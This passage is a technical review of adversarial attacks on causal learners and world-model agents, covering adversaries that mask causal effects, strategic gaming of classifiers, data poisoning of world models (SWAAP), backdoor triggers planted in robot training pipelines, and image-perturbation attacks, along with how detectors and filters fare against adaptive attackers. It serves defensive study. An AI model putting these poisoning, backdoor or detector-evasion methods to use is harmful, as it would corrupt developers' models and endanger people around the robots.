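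The game has several Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In one of them nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone. The firm's rule for graduates can then be anything, because it never meets one. Suppose the rule is to reject them, and the government sends all applicants to university. The result depends on when the firm finds out:

- If the firm has already fixed its rule, it rejects everybody, and applicants lose 1.5 on average, the cost of university.
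- If the firm knows before it chooses its rule, it hires everybody, because hiring a random applicant earns 0.5 on average and rejecting one loses 0.5. Applicants then gain 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

Hammond and colleagues call these post-policy and pre-policy interventions. They also consider a lottery that sends half the applicants to university. A firm that knows about the lottery learns nothing from a degree, so it hires everyone, and the average payoff is 5 − 0.75 = 4.25. If the firm did not know about the lottery and kept rejecting graduates, the average would be 1.75.

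In ordinary causal inference, do(X = x) has one possible effect, but here it has at least two. The firm could not tell from its records which one applies, because they contain no graduates. Similarly, an agent's records show how an adversary responded to policies the agent has tried, but not how it would respond to a new one. The agent has to predict that from the adversary's goals and options.

An agent can use a causal game to do this reasoning, but it must assume something about how each player chooses, and Hammond and colleagues also assume that all players know the game's parameters. Few defenders know an attacker's payoffs that precisely. Even when they do, a game with several equilibria can give several answers, and a cautious agent would plan for the worst of them. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework to arbitrarily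 complex interventions by relaxing earlier restrictions on the order of events. One application is commitment, which matters to any agent that must announce its policy before its opponents move.

### How a responder hides a cause

An adversary that responds can also stop the agent from learning the graph at all. Suppose an agent controls a boiler's fuel flow, X, an adversary controls a vent, A, and the pressure is

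Y = X + A

with each variable measured as a deviation from its normal level. If the adversary keeps A close to −X, the pressure hardly moves, and X and Y look unrelated even though X causes Y.

This violates faithfulness, an assumption usually defended on the grounds that effects cancel exactly only by an unlikely coincidence. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2013) shows that this defence fails for control systems, such as thermostats, cruise controls and the regulation of body temperature. Their function is to hold some quantity steady by cancelling outside influences, and they do this without fine-tuning.

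The adversary does not need to see the fuel flow or know how strongly it affects the pressure. It only has to watch the pressure and move the vent according to

rate of change of A = −k · Y

where k sets how fast it reacts. While the pressure is too high, the vent keeps opening. If fuel had twice the effect, A would settle near −2X instead of −X, and the pressure would still return to 0.

The correlations follow from this rule. Y is proportional to the rate of change of A, and over a period of length T, the average of A times its own rate of change is

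(A(T)² − A(0)²) / 2T

As long as the vent stays within limits, this shrinks to zero as T grows. A and Y are therefore uncorrelated, although each directly affects the other. Since X = Y − A, the average of X · Y is the average of Y² minus the average of A · Y, which is zero. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

correlation of X and Y = (standard deviation of Y) / (standard deviation of X)

so the better the adversary controls the pressure, the less sign there is that fuel affects it.

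Kennaway simulated a system of this form with k = 100 per second. The controller reduced the disturbance by a factor of 23.2, so the formula predicts a correlation of 1/23.2 = 0.043 between X and Y, which matches the simulation. The correlation between A and Y was 0.002. The only strong correlation, −0.999, was between A and X, the two variables with no direct arrow between them. The run contained a million measurements, but successive ones were so similar that Kennaway treats any correlation below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from chance, and measuring more often would not have helped.

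Given these data, the PC algorithm would link the fuel to the vent and leave the pressure unconnected. Intervening on the vent A would correct this. If the agent holds the vent still, the pressure Y equals the fuel X plus a constant, so their correlation becomes 1. If the agent opens or closes the vent by one unit while the fuel stays constant, the pressure moves by one unit, which reveals the arrow A → Y.

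The agent learns much less from intervening on X, even if it chooses the value by coin toss. When it raises the fuel by 5, the adversary lowers A by 5 and the pressure returns to normal. The agent may conclude that changing the fuel has almost no lasting effect, which is true only while the adversary keeps responding. If the agent then leaves the fuel 5 units too high, the pressure will rise by 5 when the adversary returns the vent to its normal position.

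Agents rarely control their adversary's vent, so they need other tests. Because the adversary cannot react instantly, a sudden rise of 1 in the fuel flow also raises the pressure by 1, and the pressure then falls back in proportion to e^(−kt). With k = 100 per second, 37 per cent of the rise remains after 0.01 seconds and less than 1 per cent after 0.05 seconds. An agent will notice the jump if it reads the gauge every 0.001 seconds, but not if it reads it every second. The agent could also add more fuel than the vent can offset, but that would be dangerous in a real boiler.

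### Gaming and improvement

Most people who respond to an algorithm are trying to get a loan, a job or a place at a school, not to hide anything, and they change whatever the algorithm rewards. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo et al., 2015) models this as a game in which the learner publishes a rule and each person then decides whether to change their features, at a cost. Its example is the number of books in a household, which correlates strongly with children's success at school. If a school used this number for admissions, parents could fill the attic with unread books.

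Suppose the school wants to admit children from homes with more than 50 books, a place is worth €2,000 to the parents, and a book costs €20. Parents will buy up to 100 books to get in, so the school should set the bar at 150. A family with 60 books buys 90 more for €1,800, while a family with 40 would have to spend €2,200 and doesn't try. The school admits exactly the children it wanted, but many families have to buy useless books. Hardt and colleagues give efficient algorithms that come close to the best possible accuracy when costs are this simple, and prove that for general costs, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable.

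Their model assumes that buying books does not change how well the child will do. For many features that is wrong, and whether it is wrong is a causal question. Suppose a person gains w for each unit of some feature, and moving the feature by d costs c · d²/2. The person chooses d to maximise

w · d − c · d²/2

which gives d = w/c. If each unit of the feature raises the true outcome by β, the outcome improves by β · w/c. If the feature is not a cause, β is zero and nothing improves.

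*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) uses the example of a company that hires programmers partly on their open-source contributions. With w = 2 and c = 4, every applicant raises their contributions by 0.5. If contributing builds skill and β is 0.8, skill rises by 0.4. If skill instead leads people to contribute more, skill stays the same. The company's old records could look identical in both cases because the two causal graphs are Markov equivalent.

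Gaming does the most damage when people differ in how easily they can do it. If c is the same for everybody and the company knows it, the company can recover each applicant's original figure by subtracting w/c. But if c is 1 for half of the applicants and 4 for the rest, the first group's contributions rise by 2 and the second group's by 0.5. The first group gains an advantage of 1.5 units that may have nothing to do with skill.

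Miller and colleagues measure improvement as the average outcome after people respond to a rule minus the average outcome before. A rule encourages improvement if this difference is positive, and gaming otherwise. They prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal graph. Suppose somebody had a method that always found such a rule or reported that none existed. To learn whether X causes Y, they could apply it to a situation in which people can directly change only X. The method would find a rule exactly when X affects Y, and repeating this for other variables would reveal the rest of the graph. The result holds even if people respond only approximately in their own best interest.

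This does not mean that a rule has to use causes. Miller and colleagues give an example in which X causes Y, Y causes Z, and the rule rewards only Z. Suppose changing X by x and Z by z costs

0.625x² − 0.75xz + 0.625z²

The negative middle term makes it easier to raise X and Z together, as when practice makes it easier to produce good code samples. With a reward of 1 per unit of Z, people raise Z by 1.25 and X by 0.75, so if each unit of X adds one unit to Y, the outcome improves by 0.75. If the middle term were positive, they would lower X by 0.75, and the same reward would make the outcome worse. A designer therefore has to know how hard these changes are for people, separately and together, as well as the causal graph.

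Later researchers have avoided the full problem of causal discovery by adding assumptions or experimenting. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) reports that some used the published rules as instruments, treating changes in the rules as experiments on people's incentives. If the company raises w from 1 to 2 and c is 4, contributions rise by 0.25. If average skill then rises by 0.2, β must be 0.2 ÷ 0.25 = 0.8. Hidden common causes do not bias this estimate, because the company chose when to change w. However, the estimate assumes that the rule affects skill only through contributions, and applicants who recognized the test could distort the result by contributing less while it ran. Horowitz and Rosenfeld also note that these methods apply only to predicting numerical outcomes, not to yes-or-no classification.

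Horowitz and Rosenfeld study how to keep predictions accurate when people's responses may change outcomes. If a classifier uses only causes, and these are independent of any unrecorded causes, people's responses change how common different feature values are but not how the features relate to the outcome. For example, if everyone raises a cause by 0.5 and the outcome rises with it, the old prediction rule remains correct. Responses do change that relationship when the classifier uses only features that correlate with the outcome without causing it, and the rule starts to predict too high. Causal predictors can therefore withstand a shift even when it depends on the predictor. Horowitz and Rosenfeld assume that the learner already knows which features are causes, and their tests on real data used simulated responses.

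### Learning against an opponent that moves at the same time

Hardt and colleagues' learner publishes a rule and waits, but many agents act repeatedly and can learn how their opponents behave. Bayesian optimization searches for good settings for a process that is slow or expensive to test, using a statistical model to choose each trial so that few are needed. Causal Bayesian optimization includes a causal graph in that model. *Adversarial Causal Bayesian Optimization* (Sussex, Sessa and colleagues, 2023) adds an adversary that can also intervene on the graph.

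In each round, the agent and the adversary act simultaneously. The adversary knows everything that happened in earlier rounds but not the agent's current action. After the round, the agent observes every variable and what the adversary did. It knows the graph, including the variables where the adversary can intervene, but has to learn the mechanisms. Its algorithm works as follows:

1. It gives every possible intervention a weight and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
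2. It updates a separate model of each mechanism, which supplies a margin of error with every prediction.
3. For every intervention, it calculates the highest average reward that any plausible set of mechanisms would have given against the adversary's actual move.
4. It increases each weight according to that reward, so interventions that would have done well become more likely.

The agent has to choose at random because an adversary can predict a fixed rule. Suppose the agent earns 1 when its choice between two options differs from the adversary's, and 0 when they match. An adversary that can predict the choice will match it every time, leaving the agent with 0. The agent can instead toss a coin and earn 0.5 a round on average, whatever the adversary does.

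Randomising works only because the adversary cannot see the current action before it moves, so the guarantees of Sussex and colleagues do not apply to an adversary that can. The same restriction would stop the adversary from hiding the boiler's fuel effect, because it cannot keep A close to −X if it has to set the vent before it sees a randomly chosen fuel flow. It could move the vent at random, but even if A varies three times as widely as X, the correlation between fuel and pressure is still 1/√(1 + 9) = 0.32.

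Under their assumptions, regret per round shrinks towards zero for common types of mechanism. But they measure standard regret rather than policy regret, so low regret does not rule out heavy losses to an adversary that reacts to the agent's earlier actions.

The graph speeds up learning by dividing one large problem into many small ones. Suppose 15 variables form a binary tree, in which each variable has at most two direct causes and the last one is the reward. The agent can set each variable to one of ten levels. Without the graph, it has to learn how the reward depends on all 15 actions at once, which have 10¹⁵ combinations. With the graph, it can learn each variable's mechanism separately, and each mechanism has at most four inputs: two causes, the agent's action and the adversary's. If each input has ten levels, there are at most 10,000 combinations per mechanism, or 150,000 in total.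 Real mechanisms are usually smooth, so the agent doesn't have to try every combination in either case, but the difference remains large. Sussex and colleagues show that for such a tree, their regret bound grows polynomially with the number of variables, while the bound for a comparable method without a graph grows exponentially. The advantage shrinks for graphs with long paths or many causes per variable, because errors multiply along the way to the reward.

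The new algorithm was tested in eight simulated environments. The adversary acted at random 20 per cent of the time and otherwise tried to minimise the agent's reward, with full knowledge of the agent's strategy and the environment. The algorithm was the best or joint best in every environment except one, which had a dense graph. In these tests, having the causal graph usually made learning faster, but it did not protect an agent that ignored the adversary. An earlier causal method used the same graph without accounting for the adversary, and its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, so it did not learn to deal with the adversary. A method that accounted for the adversary but had no graph did learn, though usually more slowly than the new algorithm.

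Sussex and colleagues also simulated a bike-sharing scheme with trip data from Louisville, Kentucky. Every night, five trucks each leave eight bikes at one of 116 depots. There are 116⁵, or about 21 billion, ways to do this, too many to give each its own weight. Each truck therefore runs its own copy of the algorithm with 116 weights and treats the other trucks as part of the environment. The reward is the number of trips the next day. The graph divides the city into regions, under the assumption that trips starting in a region depend only on the bikes there.

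Over 200 days, the agents with the graph served more trips than similar agents without it, mostly because they learned the pattern of demand faster at the start. The "adversary" was the weather and the demand for bikes, which the agents saw only afterwards. Weather changes a lot but does not respond to where the trucks go, so the experiment supports using a graph in a changing environment but does not test resistance to an opponent.

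### An unknown graph or point of entry

An agent with the wrong graph can make bad decisions as well as learn more slowly. Suppose riders in Louisville will walk across the border between two regions. Eight bikes at a depot in either region would serve 20 trips a day if the other depot were empty, but eight bikes at each would serve only 25 trips in total. If the graph has no arrow between the regions, and the agent has tried each depot only while the other was empty, it will predict 40 trips and send trucks to both. The guarantee of Sussex and colleagues requires the true mechanisms to lie within the agent's margins of error, which they may not do if the graph leaves out a cause.

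*Causal Bayesian Optimization* (Huang, Le and colleagues, 2026) compares seven causal methods and one ordinary method on thirteen data sets. No method was best everywhere, and methods without causal structure remained competitive in several settings, even though the causal methods that needed a graph usually received the correct one. Altering the graph or leaving out variables could change the rankings substantially. The paper distinguishes two kinds of failure. If the graph is correct but the records cannot determine an effect, a sound method starts out uncertain and has to run more trials. If the graph is wrong, the method can start out biased and overconfident. An adversary would prefer to cause the second failure, because an overconfident agent is slower to run the trials that would correct it.

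An agent may know how the other variables affect each other but not where the adversary intervenes. Suppose the boiler's agent guards the fuel valve and does not know about the vent. If A has averaged −2, the agent learns that the pressure is about X − 2. When the adversary closes the vent and A returns to 0, every prediction is too low by 2. Because the agent does not know what the adversary did, it also can't calculate what its other actions would have earned, so it learns only about the action it took. If the agent has K possible interventions, the best guaranteed bound on its regret against an arbitrary adversary then grows with √K instead of √(log K). For 1,000 interventions, these factors are about 32 and 2.6.

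Kenton and colleagues' method for discovering agents could help find the point of entry. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds all the others fixed except a second, and checks whether the second responds. If a decision rule responds, the experimenter cuts the decision off from everything it affects and repeats the test. An agent then stops adapting, because its choice no longer makes any difference. In the boiler, if the experimenter changed the pressure's mechanism so that opening the vent raised the pressure, the adversary would have to reverse its rule to keep the pressure steady. If the vent no longer affected the pressure, the adversary would have no reason to change the rule.

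The method needs far more control than most defenders have, since the experimenter must be able to change every mechanism, including the adversary's. It also assumes that every agent notices each change and responds in its own best interest. An adversary that recognises the test can leave the vent alone until the test is over, so the experimenter will record the vent as an ordinary part of the boiler.

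## Attacks on learned world models, with and without causal structure

An adversary that never interferes with the agent's experiments can still attack its trained model. Many planning agents use a neural world model with no explicit causal graph, so an adversary cannot poison it by adding or reversing arrows, as it could with a graph-learning algorithm. But the adversary can corrupt the predictions that determine the agent's actions, by altering either data during training or the agent's observations during use.

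### Finding a harmful model

Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, attack a common way of deploying world models, in which a developer trains a model on a large general data set and later fine-tunes it on records from the place where the robot works. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The adversary can replace only the next state, in a share ε of these records. In the main experiments, it knows the training method and the parameters the model had before fine-tuning, and it can collect clean data from the same environment.

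Searching directly for the most harmful records would be too slow, because the adversary would have to fine-tune the model and run the planner for every candidate set. The method, called SWAAP, therefore has two stages. The first ignores the records and looks for a false model M that minimises

return of π(M) in the real environment + λ · prediction error of M

where π(M) is the policy that would be best if M were true. A larger λ keeps M closer to the truth. Small errors limit the agent's regret, but an adversary can place them where they change which plan looks best.

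The search adjusts a policy and the model together. It pushes the policy towards a low return in the real environment, and it pushes the model towards predicting that this policy is nearly the best available. For the second part, the adversary has to know how the predicted return depends on each prediction. Hu and colleagues prove that making an outcome slightly more likely changes the predicted return in proportion to

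R + γV

where R is the immediate reward, V is the value of the state that follows, and γ is the discount factor. The false model should therefore exaggerate the chance of valuable outcomes after the bad policy's actions and understate it after better ones.

### Producing that model with false records

The second stage looks for records that will turn the victim's model into something like M:

1. It selects the share ε of records that fit M worst.
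2. It calculates the direction in which the victim's parameters would have to move to get closer to M.
3. It adjusts the false next states until ordinary fine-tuning would move the parameters in nearly that direction.

The false states must also look plausible, so the adversary minimises

(1 − a) · (1 − cos φ) + a · Σ(d − e)²

Here φ is the angle between the two directions, d is the distance between a false next state and the true one, and e is the clean model's prediction error for that record. The stealth weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the changes must match ordinary errors in size. The first stage took Hu and colleagues one to two hours on a desktop computer, and the second took about ten minutes.

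SWAAP was tested on TD-MPC2, an agent that repeatedly simulates 512 three-step action sequences and executes the first action of the best one. Its world model had learned from a million clean transitions, and the developer then fine-tuned it on another 5,000, 500 of which the adversary had altered. The table shows the average return on six of the twelve simulated tasks. In the "random target" column, the adversary skipped the first stage and steered the model towards randomly distorted transitions. In the last column, it installed the false model directly, which requires far more access.

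| Task | Clean | Random target | SWAAP | False model installed directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog running | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Humanoid walking | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Cheetah running | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
| Twirling a pen | 3,574 | 3,024 | 2,771 | 2,743 |
| Pushing an object | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |
| Stacking a cube | 170 | 137 | 141 | 106 |

SWAAP reduced the return by 4 to 25 per cent across all twelve tasks, with a median of about 11 per cent. The random target did more damage in pushing and stacking, so finding a harmful model first is not always worth the effort.

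These results are for cautious adversary settings. When the adversary lowered the stealth weight for the walking humanoid from 0.99 to 0.9, the return fell to 521. At that setting, the return was 844 with 1 per cent of the records altered, 739 with 5 per cent and 242 with 30 per cent. Returns varied widely between episodes, so the individual figures are rough, but the return clearly fell as more records were altered. Extra clean data helped only moderately, with a return of 679 when the same 500 false records were among 25,000 instead of 5,000.

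The attack did much more damage when the agent planned further ahead. With 1,024 candidate sequences and three planning steps, the poisoned agent's return was 656, compared with 875 for the clean agent. With six steps, the poisoned agent's return fell to 87, while the clean agent's was 812. A planner uses each predicted state to predict the next, so errors can build up.

The adversary may not need the victim's exact model. In a preliminary test, it used its own model, trained on one task, to prepare the false records for a victim model trained on many tasks. The victim's return fell by about a fifth on that task and one other, although the spread between episodes was larger than the drop.

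### The defences against SWAAP

For the walking humanoid, a developer could not catch false records before training by comparing each one with the clean model's prediction, because the average relative error was 0.090 both before and after poisoning. Hu and colleagues also tried CUSUM, a detector that adds up unusually large errors along a trajectory and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. In the pushing task, it caught 40 per cent of the poisoned trajectories when the stealth weight was 0.1, but only 8 per cent when the weight was 0.9. It also raised false alarms on 6 per cent of clean trajectories, so at a weight of 0.9 it was barely better than chance.

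Another defence, TRIM, discards the records with the largest errors during training. When it discarded 20 per cent of the records, the humanoid's return fell from 521 to 183. Hu and colleagues suspect that the attack causes TRIM to remove clean records. If all 1,000 discarded records were clean, the share of false records would rise from 10 per cent (500 of 5,000) to 12.5 per cent (500 of 4,000). That increase alone would probably not cause such a large fall. The discarded records may therefore have been especially useful, though chance may also have contributed.

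Checking the model after training looks more promising. In the pushing task, the relative prediction error during operation rose from 0.080 to 0.171. Hu and colleagues consider this a late defence because the agent may already have done harm, but a developer could first run the fine-tuned agent in a trusted test environment. An adversary that expected this could increase λ and accept a weaker attack.

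These were standard defences, which Hu and colleagues did not adapt to SWAAP. The attack's stealth term, however, uses the same clean model as the error checks, so the adversary was in effect optimising against the defender's own measure.

### From a world model to a robot's policy

SWAAP corrupts the victim's world model, but the attack in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and corrupts a policy that learns from its simulations. The adversary supplies videos of robots behaving safely, after making hard-to-see changes to the pixels. A policy trained directly on these videos would be safe. The harm appears when a developer gives them to a world model as starting points for generating more training data. The adversary knows the world model's parameters but cannot change the recorded actions,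 the rewards or the developer's instructions.

One version of the attack plants a backdoor, which makes the robot take an action chosen by the adversary whenever it sees a trigger object. The altered image makes the world model's predictions incoherent unless the learning agent picks that action, so the agent learns to pick it when the trigger is visible. Rathbun and colleagues tested this on a simple navigation task with DINO-WM, a world model that predicts image features. They corrupted 5 per cent of the starting states in five training runs. When the trigger was visible, the resulting policies chose the adversary's action much more often than unpoisoned policies did. Without the trigger, they did the task as well as unpoisoned policies, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the backdoor.

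The other version targets Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a model that generates videos of a robot from an image and a written instruction. The altered image makes the model show the robot following a dangerous instruction, such as putting a gun in a gift box, instead of the developer's safe one. Rathbun and colleagues tried nine dangerous objects and generated 20 videos of each under every condition. When the instructions were vague and the camera position differed slightly from the training data, an average of 33 per cent of the videos showed the dangerous act, from none for dynamite and a fork to all for a gun. With specific instructions and a familiar camera position, the average was 4 per cent. Without an attack, it was about 1 per cent or less.

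Developers can write specific instructions, but these reduced the average only from 33 to 23 per cent when the camera was in an unfamiliar position, and the adversary chooses the camera position. However, the generated videos were too unreliable to train a robot on, since some showed objects appearing from nowhere or a gripper holding them in impossible ways. This part of the work shows that an adversary can produce dangerous training videos, but not that a robot would learn from them.

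### Altering what the agent sees

The remaining attacks start after training and change only the images that the agent receives. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark by Zhang, Tan and colleagues, covers four agents of the Dreamer family on 20 simulated control tasks. A Dreamer agent keeps a compressed state in memory. At each step it predicts the next state, corrects the prediction using the new image, and chooses an action from the result. The adversary knows all the agent's parameters and may change each pixel by a small amount. It chooses the changes to achieve one of five effects:

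- shift the agent's actions away from those it would have chosen
- make its actions more random
- lower its estimate of future reward
- move its memory away from the correct state
- make the state inferred from the image disagree with the predicted one

Zhang and colleagues averaged performance over a range of perturbation sizes, with 1 meaning a perfect score at every size. On the ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the most robust agent scored 0.82 under random noise but only 0.35 to 0.42 under the five attacks. Testing with random noise alone would therefore have greatly overstated its resistance to attacks.

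Across 80 combinations of agent and task, lowering the reward estimate was the most damaging attack in 32, and making the actions more random was the most damaging in 28. The two attacks on memory and prediction were each the most damaging in only four, although they were often nearly as harmful. An agent with perfectly learned dynamics might therefore still be vulnerable, because an adversary can manipulate the parts that process the image and choose the action.

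The timing of the changes also mattered. For the same agent on four tasks, the average score across the five attacks was 0.52 when the adversary altered every image, 0.71 when it altered only those in the first half of an episode, and 0.78 when it altered only those in the second half. Early errors can stay in memory after the attack stops, and they leave more time for things to go wrong. Altering every second image gave a score of 0.74, but altering every fourth gave 0.93, almost the same as with random noise. An agent that receives three clean images out of every four can apparently correct most of the damage.

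The adversary does not always need the victim's parameters. On one task, Zhang and colleagues computed the changes using one agent and applied them to the other three. The changes that transferred best reduced the score to about 0.24.

A fixed list of attacks can also miss the most harmful settings. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for them. The system chooses the type of attack, the size of the change and the amount of computation to use. It starts with settings that worked on similar tasks, and a small language model then suggests new ones based on the results. The table shows the normalised drop in reward for DreamerV3, a more recent agent of the same family. The feedback search adapts an earlier automated method.

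| Tasks | Random search | Feedback search | WMAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| 20 control tasks | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

A developer who relied on random search would have seen about half the damage that a better search could find. WMAttack also worked against TD-MPC2, the agent that SWAAP poisoned, causing a drop of 0.62 on ten control tasks. The comparison with the other searches is not entirely equal, because WMAttack ran about twice as long on the control tasks. In a separate test by Guo and colleagues, removing both the use of earlier results and the correction step reduced the drop only from 0.67 to 0.62, so much of the advantage may come from something other than these two features.

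### Does causal structure help?

None of the attacked agents has an explicit causal graph, so the attacks do not show whether a graph would have protected them. Madapathi compares a causal model with three unstructured ones (an autoencoder, a recurrent network similar to Dreamer's and a small Transformer), but in environments without an adversary. All four models supply predictions to the same planner, which rejects actions whose simulated results are unsafe.

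The causal model predicted the state three steps ahead more accurately in all 396 paired comparisons. Its safety advantage was less consistent. In environments with 20 variables, it scored 0.41 on the violation scale, compared with 0.53 for the best alternative. With ten variables and actions that changed one of them, the scores were 0.25 and 0.31, but the causal model was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs, so the difference could be chance. The advantage was clearer when actions changed two variables, with the causal model safer in at least 13 of 15 paired runs.

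Part of the benefit does not require a graph. Madapathi gave the unstructured models a simple wrapper that overwrites the variables an action sets and lets the model predict the rest. This improved the recurrent network's score from 0.49 to 0.38 and the Transformer's from 0.45 to 0.36. A causal model that kept every possible arrow still scored 0.30, so a separate mechanism for each variable seems to account for some of the benefit too. The environments also suited the causal model unusually well, because their true mechanisms had the form it assumes.

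An earlier version of the same paper had claimed much more. It reported unsafe actions in 0.5 per cent of cases for the causal model and 18 per cent for the Transformer, a 36-fold difference. Madapathi has withdrawn that claim because of two mistakes:

- **The causal model had learned an empty graph.** The training penalties had removed every arrow, so each prediction depended only on the action. The structural Hamming distance was 8 in every run, which the first version took as a sign of accuracy. But the true graph had eight arrows, and the model had missed all of them.
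- **The test did not require a graph.** Every action directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable, so a model only had to know that setting a variable to some value gives it that value. The unsafe values were also larger than any in the training data. When Madapathi moved them into the training range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6 to 2.0 per cent.

The mistakes matter for security because an adversary could have deleted every arrow from a causal model and still passed the same test. A useful safety test has to include harm that reaches the safety variable through other variables.

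Hu, Zhang, Guo, Rathbun and their colleagues attacked models without explicit graphs, and Madapathi compared models with and without graphs but did not attack them. None of these studies attacked causal and non-causal world models with equal budgets, so their results do not show which kind is harder to attack. The closest evidence comes from Yan and colleagues' work on simpler bandit problems, where a causal algorithm not designed for corruption started to fail at the same corruption budget as ordinary UCB. This suggests that a graph alone gives little protection.

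For neural models, one can only reason about what a causal graph would change. If each variable has its own network, false values of one variable corrupt only the network that predicts it, whereas in a shared network they can affect every prediction. The damage would still spread during planning, because the networks that predict the variable's effects take its wrong predicted value as input.

Learning a graph also creates a new weakness, because an adversary can make the model drop a real arrow by making its effect look smaller. Suppose a variable has variance 1 and raises another by 0.10 per unit. Leaving out the arrow between them increases the squared error by 0.10² = 0.01. If the training penalty for each arrow is 0.005, the model keeps the arrow. An adversary that makes the effect look like 0.07 reduces the arrow's benefit to 0.07² = 0.0049, which is less than the penalty, so the model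 drops it. A model without the penalty would underestimate the effect by 0.03, but the causal model underestimates it by 0.10. Madapathi's environments could not reveal this problem, because every arrow in them had a weight of at least 0.5.

Even a correct causal graph would not stop SWAAP, which can change the strength of an effect without changing any arrow. It also would not stop an attack on the images, because the agent would then apply correct mechanisms to a false state. Causal structure is hardest to add when the agent has only images, because it must then learn its variables. Madapathi's causal design did worst in this case.

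### Learning dynamics from corrupted trajectories

Robust statistics can protect a world model against some false records, but the methods have to allow for the order of events. In a trajectory, each state is the outcome of one transition and the start of the next, so one false state spoils two transitions. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026), in *RobustLDS*, study this problem for systems of the form

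next state = A · current state + noise

where A is a table of weights. If there are no hidden common causes, each non-zero weight is an arrow from one variable to another a step later.

Suppose a single variable follows this rule with a weight of 0.9 and noise of variance 1. Ordinary least squares estimates the weight by dividing the sum of the products of successive states by the sum of their squares. Over 100 transitions, this gives roughly 474/526 = 0.90. If an adversary replaces one state near 0, whose neighbours are also near 0, with 50, the sum of squares rises by 2,500 while the sum of products hardly changes, so the estimate falls to 474/3,026 = 0.16.

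Several of the robust methods use the current estimate of A to choose which states to ignore, estimate A again from the transitions between the remaining states, and repeat. In the example, they should drop the false state and both transitions that involve it, which restores the estimate to about 0.9.

For a related method, Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi prove a limit on the total squared error in A. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

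k/T + n · ε

where n is the number of variables, k is the number of arrows and T is the length of the trajectory. The first term shrinks as the agent collects more data, and it is smaller if the graph has few arrows. With 50 variables, k is 150 for a sparse graph and 2,500 if every variable affects every other. But the second term, which comes from the adversary, depends on neither k nor T. In this bound, a sparse causal graph reduces the error from noise but not the error from corruption. The second term is probably too pessimistic, since Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi expect that it should be possible to replace ε with ε².

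The proof assumes that the adversary chooses which times to corrupt without looking at the data, but lets it choose any false values. SWAAP violates this assumption because it selects the records that fit its target worst. The main simulations also used large errors at random times, with up to 10 per cent of the states corrupted. Most of the robust methods clearly outperformed ordinary least squares in these tests, but large errors are the easiest to detect.

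A subtler adversary could take ten transitions that start about 4 units from zero and move each recorded outcome 1 unit towards zero. Each change is no larger than the ordinary noise, so a method that drops the largest errors would not reliably remove the altered transitions. Together the changes reduce the sum of products by 10 · 4 · 1 = 40, which lowers the estimated weight from 0.90 to 0.82.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

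Some protections do not depend on recognising false values. Signed records, for example, would stop a SWAAP adversary who alters data on the way to the developer, but not a supplier like the one in Rathbun and colleagues' attack, who can sign the altered videos. Another option is to train the model on attacked observations. In a small experiment in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026), this training reduced a measure of how strongly an attack persists by 59.5 per cent.

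Filters and detectors need a harder test, because an adversary can design its attack around them. Zhang and colleagues measured this for three ways of cleaning up images: JPEG compression, a median filter that smooths out isolated pixels, and added random noise. They calculated how much of the lost performance each one restored:

recovery = (return with defence − return without it) / (clean return − return without it)

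Suppose an agent's return is 900 without an attack, 300 under attack and 600 when it filters the attacked images. The filter restores 300 of the 600 points lost, so the recovery is 0.5. If an adversary that knows the filter can reduce the defended return to 360, the recovery falls to 0.1. Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test by letting the attacker include the filter in its calculations and search for changes that would still work after filtering.

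Compression and the median filter restored the most performance when the attacker ignored them, but also lost the most when the attacker took them into account. Added noise lost less, but only because it had helped little and sometimes reduced performance. The filters were less useful for balancing a pole than for sliding a plate, probably because smoothing blurs the thin pole that the agent needs to see.

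The same kind of test would be useful for new defences against SWAAP. The attack hides the size of its changes, but its false records still have to push the model in a common direction, whereas ordinary errors should mostly cancel out. A detector could look for that shared direction, much as Cheng and colleagues' filter for Bayesian networks looks for false records that resemble each other. This might catch SWAAP in its present form, but an adversary that knew about the detector could add a penalty for pushing too consistently. Only an experiment with such an adversary would show how much harm it could still do.
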